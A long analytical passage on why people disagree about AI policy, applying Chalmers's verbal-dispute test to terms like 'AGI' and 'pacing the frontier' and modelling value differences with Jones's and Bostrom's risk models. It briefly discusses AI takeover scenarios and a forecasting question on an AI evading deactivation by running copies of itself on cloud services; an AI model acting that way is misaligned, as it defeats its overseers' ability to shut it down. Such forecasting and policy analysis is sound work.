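Ruth and Omar, the two invented advisers, mean the same thing by "alignment is hard". Real people who disagree about AI may not, and a mapmaker can then mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in forecasts. A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement that disappears once people replace a shared word with the different things they mean by it. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that if a dispute is verbal, the two sides should stop arguing. A mapmaker therefore needs a way to check that a dispute is verbal before calling it one.

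### Banning the word

*Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 article by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is always in front of it. People can agree on these facts and still argue about the answer, because they use "go round" differently.

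Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means, and as partly verbal when it arises only partly from one. A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and real for another, so nobody can tell which it is from the sentence alone.

His test has three steps:

1. **Ban the word**, along with its synonyms.
2. **Look for a new sentence** that the two people still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute.
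3. **Draw the conclusion.** If they find such a sentence, they disagree about more than a word and can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably only verbal.

People arguing about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can ban the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. If they ban "planet" from an argument about whether Pluto is one, they may find that they disagree only about how astronomers should use the word. If restating a dispute introduces another suspicious word, they can ban that one too. The test can fail when a word is so basic that nothing else can express the dispute. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who banned it would still have moral disagreements but couldn't express them.

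The new sentence is much like a double crux. Chalmers suggests that it is part of the original dispute if both people would accept the original claim after agreeing that the new sentence is true, and reject the claim after agreeing that the sentence is false. But he excludes sentences that matter only because they would settle how to use the word. CFAR's procedure has no such rule, so two people could follow it and find a double crux about vocabulary.

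### "AGI"

The joint essay in Asterisk describes strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also see any kind of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't expect a laboratory to produce it by scaling up language models. They think developers would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit how fast they progress.

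Part of this difference is about what "AGI" means. If AGI is partly a property of the environment, then almost by definition nobody can build it in a laboratory alone. Chalmers recommends replacing a word that has two definitions with two new terms. AGI₁ could be a system that has all the "humans in the cloud" abilities before anyone deploys it widely, and AGI₂ a system that does most human work in the economy. Both teams could accept that AGI₂ requires years of deployment but would still disagree about whether a company can build AGI₁.

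The remaining question is how much real-world experience AI needs to learn a new job. One reader of the essay raised it without using the term, asking whether Narayanan and Kapoor thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If 10 examples were enough for most jobs, the need for feedback would hardly slow AI down.

The quarrel over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more verbal. At the launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang announced three days later that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that announcing this without a definition muddies the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports.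 People who did give a definition used very different ones:

| | What counts as AGI | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No formal claim |
| Forrester, a research firm | Learning, collaborating and building tools | Yes, an early form |
| Marcus, with Miles Brundage | A list of ten criteria | No; it may meet one or two |

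Forrester and Marcus would disagree less if they set aside the word "AGI". According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts accept that Astra retains what it learns only for a session, still collaborates unreliably, and needs close supervision. Marcus could agree with all of that and still refuse to call Astra AGI.

Marcus and OpenAI may have a real disagreement about whether Astra's benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's own figures give some reason to doubt that they do. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a benchmark for automating multi-step work. We can't apply the test to Huang's claim until he says what he meant.

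### "Normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception among technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. The benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, so institutions have many chances to influence both. Electricity was normal in this sense, even though it transformed society. They admit "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but didn't think it would make the contrast clear.

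Many readers took "normal" to mean that AI was mundane or that its progress would stall. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities improve rapidly. Another reader thought Narayanan expected chief executives to hand most of their big decisions to AI one day, and called the title a "huge misnomer".

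That reader may agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what will happen. The two wrote in the joint essay that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the Industrial Revolution did with physical ones. If the reader expects the same thing over the same period, the disagreement is only about whether to call it normal.

The dispute with the *AI 2027* team survives the ban, but it separates into two claims about the world:

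- Obstacles outside AI systems will keep the effects of AI gradual, even if AI learns to improve its own design.
- People can control advanced AI without solving alignment, and doing so isn't especially hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the arguments for these claims hardly overlap, so someone can consistently accept one and not the other. A manager who has seen how slowly companies adopt new software might accept the first and have no opinion about the second. The second claim is more relevant to a moratorium, so a map with a single box for "AI is normal technology" would overstate the manager's opposition to one.

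Narayanan and Kapoor also say that many limits on AI's power *should* stay outside AI systems. That is a recommendation, so better forecasts alone can't settle whether it is right.

### "Existential catastrophe"

The Forecasting Research Institute's study defined "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or a collapse that starts before 2100 and keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of healthy and fairly prosperous people.

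Suppose someone like the reader who objected to the study's focus on extinction puts the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 20%, made up of a 4% chance of extinction and a 16% chance of permanent AI rule without a collapse. She would answer 4% to the institute's question but 20% to AI Impacts' question, which asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A mapmaker who compared the two surveys would find a 16-point disagreement between answers that reflect the same beliefs.

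This problem affected the study too. The participant who moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover did not necessarily become less worried.

We can apply Chalmers's test by replacing the phrase with specific events. The two groups still disagreed widely when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, so their dispute wasn't only verbal. But one of their main disagreements, over whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every living human, matters a great deal for extinction and very little for whether people lose power.

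The replacement may also need testing. The study's best shared question depended partly on whether AI could avoid deactivation "in the wild". A reader asked whether an AI could meet this condition by paying to run copies of itself on several cloud services, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Two forecasters who expected the same events could give different probabilities because they understood the question differently.

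### Agreeing to "pace the frontier"

Chalmers also describes the opposite error, in which people seem to agree only because they mean different things by a word. This error is easier to miss because people have little reason to investigate an agreement.

The phrase "pacing the frontier" is a good example. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The employees wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but didn't ask it to slow down yet.

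Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models, though he did not want them to halt it. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

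Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported the first two replies on the day Amodei's essay came out. The details of what each man supported are less similar than the headlines suggest:

| | What he supported | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside evaluators inside each company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments | Evaluators with access like that of employees |
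| Altman | Pacing, independent evaluators and shared safety standards | The same kind of evaluators |
| Musk | "Dario is right", plus an earlier proposal that rivals review each other's models before release | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis | Amodei's "right path forward", plus his own proposal for a standards body to test models before release | Nothing specific |

Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes Musk's and Hassabis's proposals. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

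Without the word "pace", the question is whether companies should now accept a common limit on how fast their models improve. Amodei wanted one, but thought some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. Altman accepted that safety work would make progress slower than it could be. He said OpenAI already wrote a "safety case" before training runs it expected to make a model significantly more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Hassabis's standards body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Musk's peer review wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down.

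All four therefore wanted outsiders to examine advanced models more closely, but this did not amount to a shared plan to slow down. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The only step Anthropic had promised to take alone was to let evaluators in, so the acceleration looks hypocritical only to readers who think it had promised to slow down.

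In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his objection is mainly about feasibility; otherwise, even a perfectly enforceable treaty might not change his advice.

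In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made pacing more concrete by proposing common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would agree not to cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki hadn't said what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Until somebody specifies those details, people who want very different speeds can all support the proposal.

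### When a definition triggers action

Some verbal disputes are worth having. Chalmers points out that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" can seriously affect people's lives, because laws use those words. The words in contracts and promises can matter for the same reason.

Company policies can work the same way. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them in well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI then restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. Someone who accepts all the test results but denies that Astra is "Critical" is disagreeing about a word, and also about who should have access to those abilities.

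Whether Anthropic kept its commitment to "employee-like access" depends on what the phrase means. By October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic couldn't veto METR's findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could publicly question, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Mowshowitz argues that companies are no longer offering everything the phrase promised.

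Lawmakers would face similar questions under Amodei's proposal for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, since they would have to specify how much AI research people must still do themselves. Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute. For example, a law might cover any model that scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard setup, which removed that reasoning. Two legislators could accept both scores and still disagree about which setup the law should specify, because one is more afraid of missing a dangerous model and the other of restricting a harmless one.

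## Differences in values

The two legislators who want different tests written into law disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is a difference in values. The same kind of difference can lead people to disagree about whether to build AI or pause.

In the table used earlier to define a crux, an unnecessary pause scores 80 points, 20 fewer than building. Someone who minds delay less might give it 95:

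| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Expected score if "hard" is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Pause, for someone who minds delay | 80 | 40 | 72 |
| Pause, for someone who minds it less | 95 | 40 | 84 |

With the new score, a pause is worth 95 − 55*h* and building is worth 100 − 100*h*, where *h* is the probability that alignment is hard. Building is therefore better only when *h* is below 1/9, instead of 1/3. If one person uses the old score and another uses the new one, they will give opposite advice whenever they share an estimate of *h* between about 11% and 33%, such as 20%. Alignment research could lead them to the same advice only by moving their estimates out of that range.

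Two people can give different scores and still share the same values. If one minds delay more because only she expects AI to cure cancer within ten years, they disagree about a forecast. Their values differ only if they would still disagree once they agreed on what each option leads to. Formal models help here because they let us hold the forecasts fixed and change only the values.

### Tolerance of risk

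In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023; a version was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simple model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. He says he made up the risk figure. A planner decides when to stop the AI, and if humanity has survived, people keep the living standard they have reached.

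The planner should run AI for another year only if

g > δ · v(c),

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the annual risk of extinction, and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the planner should stop when *v* reaches 10.

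People value a year of life more as they get richer. How much more depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a certain level, however much a person consumes.

| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
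|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

These three planners hold the same forecasts and give the same scores to extinction (0) and present American life (6). They disagree only about how much better a richer life would be. If γ is 2, the score cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would improve life by no more than a sixth.

Beliefs still matter in this model, because at an annual risk of 2%, all three planners should refuse to run AI (2% × 6 is more than 10%). Income matters too, since poorer people have more to gain from growth. If γ is 2, someone who lives on half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption. At the 2% annual risk that the average American refuses, this person should want to run AI for about five years, with a total risk of about 10%.

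It is debatable how far γ is a value, since the extent to which money improves people's lives is partly a question of fact. But Jones points out that if γ is 1 or less, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, and rejecting a figure because of the gambles it would justify is a value judgement.

The planners accept much more risk if AI also extends life. In a second version of the model, with a single risk at the start, a planner with a γ of 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does.

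### People alive now and future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people who already exist count. His analysis centers on the longer lives that superintelligence could give them. He compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now increases life expectancy when

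(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below 97%. That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Risk now is 20% | Risk now is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
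| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lifespans | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The answer also depends on which living people the planner has in mind. If we put other life expectancies into Bostrom's formula for the first row, with a risk of 50%, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and secure, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait. Believing that a life is complete at about 70 would lengthen it. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems to offer little now because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

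Counting future generations changes the answer far more. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. The best time to launch is when another year of research would add no more to humanity's chance of survival than the other dangers would take away. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, that takes about 29 years, compared with eight months in the table, which uses the same forecasts about AI. In a 2021 post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder weighed the same two dangers and found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

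However, caring about the future does not always favour caution. Jones considers an AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately. When his planner gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2) if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. That planner must choose between using AI now and never using it. Someone who could wait for a safer AI would have little reason to accept a 91% risk, and Jones agrees that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes the option of a pause, which was the best choice in some cases after he corrected an error in his code.

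Bostrom says that his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that he doesn't think only existing people's interests matter. Several readers on LessWrong still objected to his starting point. One, whom another reader identified as Jan Kulveit, said that existing people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as for the world not to end. Another said that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live, and others pointed to falling birth rates. His critic answered that countries plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

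The critic has the stronger argument. People can care much less about each future person than about themselves and still think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Bostrom's shortest waits make sense only for someone who gives future people no weight.

### Liberty and security

Aschenbrenner's plan puts security first, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on liberty. Concern for liberty can be a reason to oppose a moratorium as well as a race led by one government. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong apparatus of control, which could push the world towards totalitarianism.

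Suppose two advisers agree that a national AI project would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 10%. Since the project removes five points of extinction risk and adds eight points of dictatorship risk, each adviser should support it only if they think a dictatorship would be less than five-eighths as bad as extinction. One reader of Bostrom's paper feared that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, which the reader considered worse than death. Anyone with that view should oppose the project, even though it makes human survival more likely.

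Another reader replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better. This is a good reason to think servitude is less likely, but it doesn't affect how bad servitude would be.

### Democratic consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent, since requiring it would amount to a ban.

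Consent differs from the scores in the table because it concerns who has the right to decide. An adviser who thinks there is a 5% chance that alignment is hard would give building 95 points and pausing 78. If she accepts Häggström's principle, she should still refuse to build until most people have agreed.

Häggström expects the average person to reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion, and if he is wrong, his principle would no longer rule out a launch. A moratorium also imposes a decision on people who might have chosen to take the risk, such as someone with a fatal illness. Anyone who values consent therefore has to decide whether a pause also needs majority support or only building does.

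### AI successors

Most people would consider it a catastrophe if AI replaced humanity. Häggström mentions a group called AI successionists who favour this. One of Bostrom's readers, by contrast, described a universe remade by an alien intelligence as a "horrible scar".

This difference can make alignment irrelevant to someone's advice. In the original table, if alignment is hard, building scores 0 and a pause scores 40. The 0 assumes that a world run by misaligned AI is worthless. A successionist who scores that world above 40 should want to build however likely alignment is to be hard, because building then beats a pause in both cases. A more selective successionist, who would welcome only AI with rich experiences or good values, would still have reason to care about what developers build.

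### What studies of risk could not detect

The best evidence that values matter little comes from *Why They Disagree* and the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, both of which traced disputes about existential risk mainly to causal beliefs and forecasts. Almost nobody in either study would accept human extinction. If people share the value that seems to matter most, their other differences in values might be too small to explain why their advice differs.

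However, people who agree about extinction have agreed on only one of the scores. Jones's three planners agree about extinction but accept risks of 33%, 4% and 2%. The two people who give hard alignment a 20% chance also agree about what happens if a launch goes wrong, and disagree only about how bad a delay would be.

Someone can estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 without judging how bad a delay would be, how much liberty matters, or who should decide. In Rosenberg and colleagues' main results, two people with identical forecasts and opposite values would therefore have appeared to agree completely. The researchers also recruited people for their high or low estimates of the risk, so the gap they set out to explain was a gap in forecasts.

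The podcast guests in *Why They Disagree* could discuss any topic, and values were more prominent in one comparison that touched on policy. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but Dalio wanted society to treat this as an emergency and Altman was unworried. *Why They Disagree* used language models to trace their disagreement to four roots. Two were causal questions about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the job market would recover without help. The other two were value questions about whether the change was desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action.

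This pair isn't typical of the whole debate about jobs, in which only 6.7% of the roots concerned values, although values made up 15.8% of the premises. So a subject closer to policy doesn't always reveal differences in values. But the researchers paired guests by whether they were optimistic or pessimistic, not by what they wanted governments to do, so even this result is only weak evidence about disputes over policy.

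These studies give good reason to think that people disagree about the size of the risk mainly because they disagree about how AI works and what it will do, but they don't show how much of the disagreement over policy comes from values. To test this directly, researchers could tell both groups exactly what the benefits and drawbacks of a pause would be, then ask for the highest risk of extinction at which they would still build AI. If nearly everyone answered about 1%, the gap between the groups' forecasts would explain most of a split over whether to pause. If the answers ranged from 0.1% to 30% within each group, a person's forecast would be a poor guide to what they would recommend.

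### Whether values shape the forecasts

Values can be hidden in conclusions that sound factual, such as LeCun's conclusion that the risks of AI are manageable. Whether a 5% risk is "manageable" depends on how much risk someone would accept for the benefits, so two people with the same estimate could describe it differently. *Why They Disagree* would then count one of them as an optimist and the other as a pessimist. Asking people for a probability avoids this problem.

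Values also influence what researchers study. Häggström criticises Bostrom for publishing an analysis that considers only existing people and leaving future generations to later work that Bostrom admits he may never do. Another reader complains that the paper has detailed scenarios for AI safety but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will extend life without superintelligence. Someone who read only papers like this one could reason correctly and still end up with a lopsided view of the alternatives to superintelligence.

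People may also believe what suits their values, and the surveys of researchers couldn't rule this out. For instance, someone who hopes to live for 1,400 years has a motive to think that AI is safe. A map could then correctly list a forecast as the root of a dispute even though new evidence about that forecast would change very few minds.

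## Temperament, risk perception and cultural worldview

An anxious person and a cheerful one could read the same evidence about AI, want the same things for humanity, and still make different forecasts. People who explain the AI debate by temperament often have this in mind, but they may mean any of three things. Personality could affect how worrying a danger feels, habits of reasoning could affect which arguments someone finds persuasive, and group loyalty could affect which dangers someone accepts as real. These influences can vary independently, so a calm person may still trust theoretical arguments and have friends who worry about AI.

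### Personality and worry

Psychologists often describe personality using five traits: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions). A national survey of 47,951 New Zealand adults in 2018 and 2019 measured these traits and a sixth, honesty–humility. Respondents also rated their support for strict limits on the development and use of AI.

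| Trait | Change in support for each standard deviation of the trait |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +0.058 standard deviations |
| Neuroticism | +0.024 |
| Honesty–humility | +0.022 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.015 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | −0.002 (not significant) |
| Openness | −0.050 |

These effects are tiny. Together, the six traits explain 1.6% of the variation in support. If we used them to guess whether someone's support was above or below the median, we would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Being a woman predicted support almost twice as strongly as agreeableness did. The survey didn't define AI and took place years before most people had used a chatbot, so few respondents were probably thinking about superintelligence.

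*On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, based on 639 people from British and Arab samples, distinguishes AI that people can avoid from AI they have to use, and notes that researchers often treat AI as uniform. Someone may resent having to use a bank's chatbot and have no opinion about an AI moratorium, so a general measure of attitudes to AI is a poor substitute for a question about policy.

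Being cautious in general is also different from taking warnings about AI seriously. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) examines people's reluctance to face gloomy predictions about AI. The researchers thought risk-averse people might be less reluctant, but found the two traits largely independent.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports personality data on people closer to the debate. In 2024, AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help attract people to this work.

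There are reasons to doubt that explanation. In a separate 2018 survey of effective altruists, the men scored lower on neuroticism than the general public. AE Studio also found a group of extremely optimistic people among the leaders of alignment organisations, so working on a possible catastrophe doesn't require a gloomy disposition. And AE Studio recruited almost all its participants through posts on two forums, and those posts may have attracted people who like personality tests.

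Rosenberg and colleagues had only impressions of their participants' personalities. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and communicated more by email, which suggested that they "may be more conscientious". But most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and people probably have to be diligent to earn that title, so the difference may have more to do with being a superforecaster than with being sceptical.

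Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to experience, but nobody measured this. Even if the guess were right, it would be hard to use. In the New Zealand survey, more open people were slightly less likely to want strict regulation. Openness might make someone more willing to believe a strange argument about superintelligence, but also more eager to see what AI can do.

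### Theory and past experience

The evidence about reasoning is stronger. The sceptics in the study assumed that the world usually changes slowly and gave theoretical arguments less weight than the concerned participants did.

Blake, one of the sceptics, told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other group was over the long chain of events needed for extinction. Others stressed how long new technology takes to spread, or expected people to respond as the danger grew. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought past cases were less useful than usual for forecasting something so new. He also denied that the argument was long or convoluted. In his view, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem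 to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

This difference was especially clear on one question because the two groups made the same forecast. The median person in each gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Such a solution would reduce the median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's.

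The sceptics' forecasts had little room to fall, but that can't fully explain the difference, because a collapse in AI investment would have halved the median sceptic's forecast, to 0.05%. Trust in people may explain part of it. The concerned group would have chosen the panel that decided whether the solution counted, so a sceptic could have ignored the panel's answer out of distrust for its members.

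If sceptics distrust long arguments in general, they should distrust long arguments for optimism too. On the podcast analysed in *Why They Disagree*, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The two sides also used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values once the researchers controlled for topic. If an argument needs all of its premises and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the average pessimistic argument has a 54% chance of being sound and the average optimistic one 56%. Argument length therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either side, so a sceptic needs a further reason to treat survival as the default.

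An invented calculation shows how far distrust of theory could explain the gap between the groups. Suppose past experience suggests a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the theoretical argument, taken at face value, suggests 40%. A forecaster who gives the theory a weight of *w* and past experience the rest arrives at

40% · w + 0.1% · (1 − w).

| Weight given to theory | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
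| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.12% |

The top and bottom forecasts match the two groups' final medians. Someone who thought theoretical arguments of this kind were right only one time in 20 would still put the risk at about 2%, far above the sceptics' median of 0.12%. To reach that median, a forecaster would have to give the theory a weight of one in 2,000. More likely, the sceptics also rejected particular steps in the argument. Many saw no strong reason to expect an AI to develop goals that would lead it to kill people. This is an ordinary belief about AI, and a crux map can include it.

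### Culture and group loyalty

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the way of life they prefer. Their approach, cultural theory, describes four outlooks. Individualists value free exchange, so they tend to doubt dangers that would justify restricting business. Egalitarians dislike inequality and are quick to see danger in what powerful companies make. Hierarchists trust experts and officials to manage technology and worry more about disorder. Fatalists expect to have little control over what happens.

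The theory implies that a person's worries about different dangers should go together. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes a test of this that sorts American adults into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits, then compares how the groups see problems such as speeding and drunk driving. Researchers could run a similar test on people who publish plans by asking them about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and vaccines. A general distrust of technology is a poor explanation for the views of someone who fears only AI. Elon Musk, for instance, supported Amodei's call to slow AI down while running a company that builds rockets.

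The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues developed a psychological version of the theory called cultural cognition. An ordinary person's opinion about a distant risk has almost no effect on that risk, but disagreeing with friends about it can damage those friendships. People therefore have a motive to interpret evidence in a way that keeps them in good standing with their group.

In a 2009 experiment, Kahan's team asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Some received balanced information about its possible risks and benefits, and others received none. People with different cultural outlooks had similar opinions when they received no information. The same information made individualists who accepted hierarchy more favourable to nanotechnology and egalitarians who put the community first more worried about it.

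This doesn't prove that people were protecting their identity, because the groups may have started with different beliefs about how well companies test new products. Someone who thinks companies test carelessly could reasonably find the risks more alarming, without caring what friends think. The outlook questionnaires also ask about politics, including whether the government interferes too much in people's lives, so using the answers to predict support for regulation is partly circular. In studies by the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, questionnaires based on cultural theory explained only a small part of the differences in how people rated risks.

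Researchers have found a similar pattern for AI. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers studying for a master's degree in computer science. In a statistical model that estimated several possible influences together, individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology all had important effects on attitudes to six uses of AI. The benefits people expected affected whether they wanted AI used, but not how they wanted it governed. This suggests that better news about AI's benefits could make people keener to use it without making them want looser rules.

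Party loyalty may matter more as AI becomes a political issue. According to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, American voters' views of AI already match their wider political preferences, and people who are more optimistic about AI favour retraining and other help for workers. But the policies in that study concern jobs. Party is a poor guide to who supports a moratorium on superintelligence, which both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice have backed.

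A researcher's professional circle may matter more than political party. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, learning whether superforecasters had become more worried would remove about 1.15% of the median sceptic's uncertainty, but only 0.43% of the median concerned participant's. The difference could reflect trust in the superforecasters' reasoning or a wish to fit in. An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same argument, randomly attributing it to a superforecaster or an alignment researcher, and asking half the participants to give their opinion publicly and half anonymously. If people followed their own group's experts only in public, a wish to fit in would be the better explanation.

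### Holding beliefs and values fixed

For a crux map, the important test is whether a trait still predicts what someone recommends once their beliefs and values are held fixed. Suppose two people agree on the chance that alignment is hard and on how good or bad every outcome would be. If the more anxious one still tends to recommend a pause, the map has left something out. If they recommend the same thing, anxiety may have influenced their forecasts earlier on, but the map is right about which belief would change their advice. (A dislike of gambling could count as either a trait or a value, so researchers would have to classify it before running the test.)

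AE Studio trained a model to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their answers about personality and values, and its predictions were significantly better than chance. One of these opinions was support for "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", which more than 60% of the researchers shared. The most useful predictor was how much they valued liberty.

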